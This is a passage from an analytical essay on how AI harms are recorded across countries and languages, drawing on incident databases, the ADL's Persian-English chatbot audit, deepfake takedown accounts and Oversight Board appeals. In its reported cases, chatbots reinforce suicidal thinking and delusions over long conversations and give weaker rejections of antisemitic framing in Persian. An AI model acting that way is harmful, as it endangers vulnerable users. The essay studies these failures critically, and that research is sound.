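| United States | 33 | 340 million | 1.0 |
| India | 7 | 1.45 billion | 0.05 |

Relative to population, almost 100 times as many AI harms are recorded in Kosovo as in the United States, and 20 times as many in the United States as in India. Atherton warns against reading these clusters as differences in how often AI harms people, because they partly reflect what the editors researched in those months. The search in Kosovo also suggests that a similar search in India might find many more cases.

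Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the database keeps adding old cases, so the counts for past years change too. A forecast that matches this year's download could therefore fail to match next year's.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. It had about 18,935 entries in November 2026, according to the OECD, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how it works:

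1. A commercial service, Event Registry, groups more than 150,000 news articles a day into events and passes on those that mention AI.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
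4. Another model reads three leading articles and fills in details such as the country.
5. The system merges events that appear to be the same.

The monitor has no public submissions yet, so a harm that no news outlet covers can't enter it. The OECD does not list the languages of its news outlets. The monitor gathers articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. A death that leads to a lawsuit and then a trial could therefore count as three events, which would inflate the figures for countries where such cases often reach court.

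Some entries record test results rather than events in the ordinary sense. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, held more than 25,000 test conversations with six models in 2025 and found gaps in all of them, with Grok ranked last, according to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. The OECD's monitor logged this result as *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026) and described the harms as realised. A language can therefore have more recorded "incidents" than another because researchers test it more often.

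The OECD's data are better suited to studying news coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses them to sort reports into 14 themes and track each theme's share of coverage over time.

### Chatbot harms per person

Recorded harm per user would be a fairer comparison than the number of cases. The calculation is

recorded rate = recorded cases ÷ number of chatbot users

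The cases in the table are the chatbot entries that the AI Incident Database added between February and July 2026. The rates use population in place of the number of users, so they are comparable only if the same share of people use chatbots in each country.

| Country | Cases (minimum) | Population | Cases per 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9 | 340 million | 0.26 |
| Canada | 2 | 41 million | 0.49 |
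| Finland | 1 | 5.6 million | 1.8 |

The United States has the most cases but the lowest rate of the three. Finland's rate is about seven times as high, but it comes from one case, a school stabbing in Pirkkala that the attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to plan. The 95% interval for a single case runs from almost zero to about 5.6 cases, or 10 per 10 million people, so Finland's true rate could easily be below the American one. Differences in chatbot use add uncertainty: if Finns were twice as likely as Americans to use chatbots, Finland's rate per user would be about three and a half times the American rate.

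Chatbot use probably can't explain the American total by itself. These entries include only one Chinese case, in which a Tencent chatbot insulted a user who wanted help with code. Since China has 1.4 billion people, the recorded American rate per person is about 37 times the Chinese one. If use alone explained that gap, fewer than 3% of Chinese people could be using chatbots even if every American did, and the real share is far higher. Either Chinese chatbots are much safer, or most of the harm they do is missing from the database.

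Neither table shows which language people were using, and a person's location doesn't reliably indicate it. The Canadian cases include a suicide in Montreal, where people speak both French and English, and someone in Texas may well use ChatGPT in Spanish.

### Why so many known cases are American

American courts give families a reason to make their evidence public. Those who sue OpenAI can quote a dead relative's chat history in the complaint, and reporters can then write about it. Families in other countries may have similar evidence but no lawyer willing to take on a company based in California.

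Some foreign families do sue in American courts. The parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon filed a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking before his death. The AI Incident Database lists the case on its *Large language model developers* page. The database would count the case under Lebanon, but it might have missed the death if the parents had not sued in the United States.

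Safeguards also fail in English, as Grok's did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Those tests used single requests, whereas several of the recorded cases involve people who talked to a chatbot for weeks or months. One user in the database spent more than 20 hours a week with a version of ChatGPT customised as a boyfriend. Training a model to refuse a request for bomb instructions may do little to protect someone whose delusions it gradually starts to reinforce. Companies may have spent more on safety in English without spending much on this danger.

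So all three explanations are probably partly true. The American cases show that heavy investment does not prevent serious harm, but they can't show whether an hour of conversation is more dangerous in English than in Arabic. A large enough difference in recording can reverse the ranking, as in the invented example at the start, and the search in Kosovo suggests such differences can be very large.

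### Deepfakes in Sinhala and English

Audits avoid much of this problem because researchers look for failures themselves instead of waiting for news. A good audit of deepfakes would report similar fake videos in several languages to the platform and count how many it removed. One article in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety's *Special Issue on Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World* (2026) appears to have done this. According to the issue's summary, the article documents that deepfakes in South Asian languages stay online after people report them, while English equivalents come down.

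*Deepfakes in the Global South* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2026) draws on three online workshops held in 2025, each about three hours long, with 15 people in Sri Lanka, 22 in India and 12 in Bangladesh. The researchers recruited the 49 participants, who included journalists, lawyers, fact-checkers and activists, mainly through their own professional networks. They asked participants about deepfakes they had encountered and analysed the discussions for common themes. They did not report a sample of videos or calculate a removal rate.

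The comparison with English comes from participants' accounts and a demonstration in the Sri Lankan workshop. A technologist showed that a manipulated political video in Sinhala had stayed online for weeks despite several reports, while superficially similar content in English was gone within hours. The difference could have other causes, such as more people reporting the English content or that content breaking a clearer rule.

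The participants' other accounts suggest that a complaint can fail at several points. When an Indian fact-checker sent forensic evidence that election material was fake, the platform sent an automated reply that the evidence was insufficient. A lawyer in Bangladesh could not find anyone at the platforms to receive a complaint. In Sri Lanka, networks of journalists and civil society groups took the worst cases to people they knew on the platforms' safety teams. If such contacts make removal more likely, a removal rate will partly measure how well connected the complainants are.

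More moderators would not help with every harm the participants described. Fake doctors gave medical advice in videos that spread through WhatsApp, and a patient reportedly stopped taking prescribed medicine after watching one. WhatsApp messages are encrypted, so moderators generally see them only if a recipient reports them.

An audit would not have to be very large to settle the question. Suppose a platform removed 80% of reported deepfakes in English and 60% in Sinhala. Researchers would need about 80 videos in each language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to match the videos by type and popularity, and report them on the same days from similar accounts. Finding 80 well-matched pairs may be the hardest part, since researchers could not upload new deepfakes of real people without doing harm.

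### Antisemitism in Persian and English

For ADL's *Lost in Translation*, researchers wrote eight questions that someone who had come across conspiracy theories about the Iran war might ask. Between 9 and 30 March 2026, they put the same questions to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 in two languages, ten times in each. ADL (2026) announced the results on 8 July.

In Persian, every model was less likely to identify and reject antisemitism. When asked in English whether Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews" in the war, Grok answered that no credible evidence supported this and that the phrase echoed antisemitic conspiracy theories. In Persian, one answer was that Trump was not a puppet "in the strictest sense". Another question was whether recent American behaviour had been "Jewlike". Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope in English, but in Persian it usually discussed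 national interests and strategy instead.

The ADL attributes some of this to ordinary Persian usage. The Persian word for "Jewlike" is a familiar insult, so Persian training text will include it many times with nobody objecting. The ADL acknowledges that it applied a Western framework for identifying antisemitism, though native speakers from Iran reviewed its questions and findings.

Other differences are harder to attribute to culture. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links to sources in its English answers and none in its Persian answers. In Persian, Gemini described how the United States would probably be involved in a future war, although the war had already begun. One possible reason is that the chatbots searched the web less often for Persian questions. If so, developers might be able to fix the problem without new safety training in Persian.

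The audit has several weaknesses:

- It gives no failure rates. The researchers compared the answers by reading them, so it's impossible to tell whether Persian was slightly worse or ten times worse.
- Another Gemini model translated the Persian answers into English, and a native speaker checked only 20 of the responses. Even if all 20 were accurate, as many as 14% of the translations could have been wrong. The count of links does not depend on translation.
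- The numbers don't add up. Eight questions, ten repeats, four models and two languages make 640 answers, but the ADL reports 800, which would require ten questions.

The ADL chose the topic because antisemitic tropes about the conflict were spreading online, and it deliberately included insults that are better known in Iran than in the United States. These choices were sensible for finding failures, but they make the results a poor guide to Persian answers in general. A comparison with Turkish or French would show whether the Persian answers were unusually bad or the English ones unusually good.

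The result matches the direction of the investment prediction but does not test the size of the effect. The ADL's explanation is that Persian text seldom labels antisemitism as such, which would produce the same gap even if developers spent heavily on safety in Persian.

### Whose appeals the Oversight Board hears

Appeals can also put harm on record. Users who think Meta wrongly removed a post, or wrongly left one up, can appeal to the Oversight Board, which picks a small share of appeals and publishes its decisions. Chala (2026), in *Platform Oversight in Practice*, analysed 147 decisions from 2020 to 2025.

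The board handles cases in two main ways. In a full review, a panel considers the case and gives its reasons. The board issues a summary decision when Meta has already reversed its decision after the board drew attention to the post. This route is presumably quicker for the user.

| | Coded as English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 93 | 54 |
| Summary decision | 49% | 28% |
| Meta overruled after full review | 64% | 73% |

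The difference is statistically significant for summary decisions (p = 0.01) but not for full reviews (p = 0.43). Chala could compare only 72 cases in the full-review test, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about 30 percentage points or more. The journal's editors describe the pattern as a structural advantage for English-language cases. Users who get a summary decision may recover their posts sooner, but a full review can also produce recommendations that change Meta's rules for everyone.

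The main problem is that 75 of the 147 decisions do not state the language of the post, and Chala coded all of them as English. Only 18 cases were definitely in English alone. Chala argues that many of the 75 were in other languages, so the true difference is probably larger. That holds if summary decisions and full reviews omit the language equally often. But summary decisions may well omit it more often, in which case the coding alone could create the pattern.

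The published totals are enough to calculate how large that imbalance would have to be. Of the 72 cases with a stated language, 54 (75%) were not English-only. Suppose this share was the same in summary decisions and full reviews, so that language made no difference to how the board handled a case. Chala's percentages would still appear if 33% of summary decisions and 60% of full reviews stated the language. That imbalance is plausible. Chala reports checks with other codings for the rates at which the board overruled Meta, but not for the use of summary decisions.

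The geography of the cases is clearer evidence of selection. More than two-thirds of appeals in 2021 came from the Global North, according to earlier research that Chala cites. Yet 80 of the 147 published decisions concern the Global South, 45 concern the Global North, and 22 cover both. A researcher who counted appeals would conclude that Meta makes most of its mistakes in the Global North, while one who counted decisions would conclude the opposite. Neither count measures where the mistakes occur, because appeals depend on who knows about the board and can use its forms, and decisions depend on which cases the board considers important.

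### Which records can test the prediction

Incident databases could support better estimates if researchers compared two of them. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping:

estimated total = cases on list 1 × cases on list 2 ÷ cases on both lists

Suppose two databases list 40 and 50 chatbot harms in English, with 20 in both, which gives an estimated total of 100. In Amharic they list 5 and 4, with 1 in both, which gives an estimated total of 20. Together the databases contain 70 different cases in English and 8 in Amharic, a ratio of about nine to one, but the ratio of the estimated totals is only five to one.

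The method assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely on the news, so they break this assumption. Both lists will include a widely reported death and miss an unreported one, which makes the estimate too low, especially where the press is weak. Records from coroners, hospitals or crisis helplines would make a better second list.

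Audits with matched requests are the best available test of whether safeguards are weaker in some languages, because researchers know how many requests they made and count every failure equally, whether or not a journalist hears of it. To estimate total harm, they would also need developers to publish the number of conversations in each language.

Recorded cases can help auditors decide what to test. Judging by the lawsuits, long conversations about suicide and delusions are among the most dangerous uses of chatbots, but the language tests described earlier did not cover them. Researchers could write a few dozen such conversations, have native speakers adapt them into Persian, Amharic and Spanish, and run each one many times. Ranking the languages by investment gap beforehand would let them test the prediction on the kind of harm where the American cases seem to be the strongest evidence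 against it.
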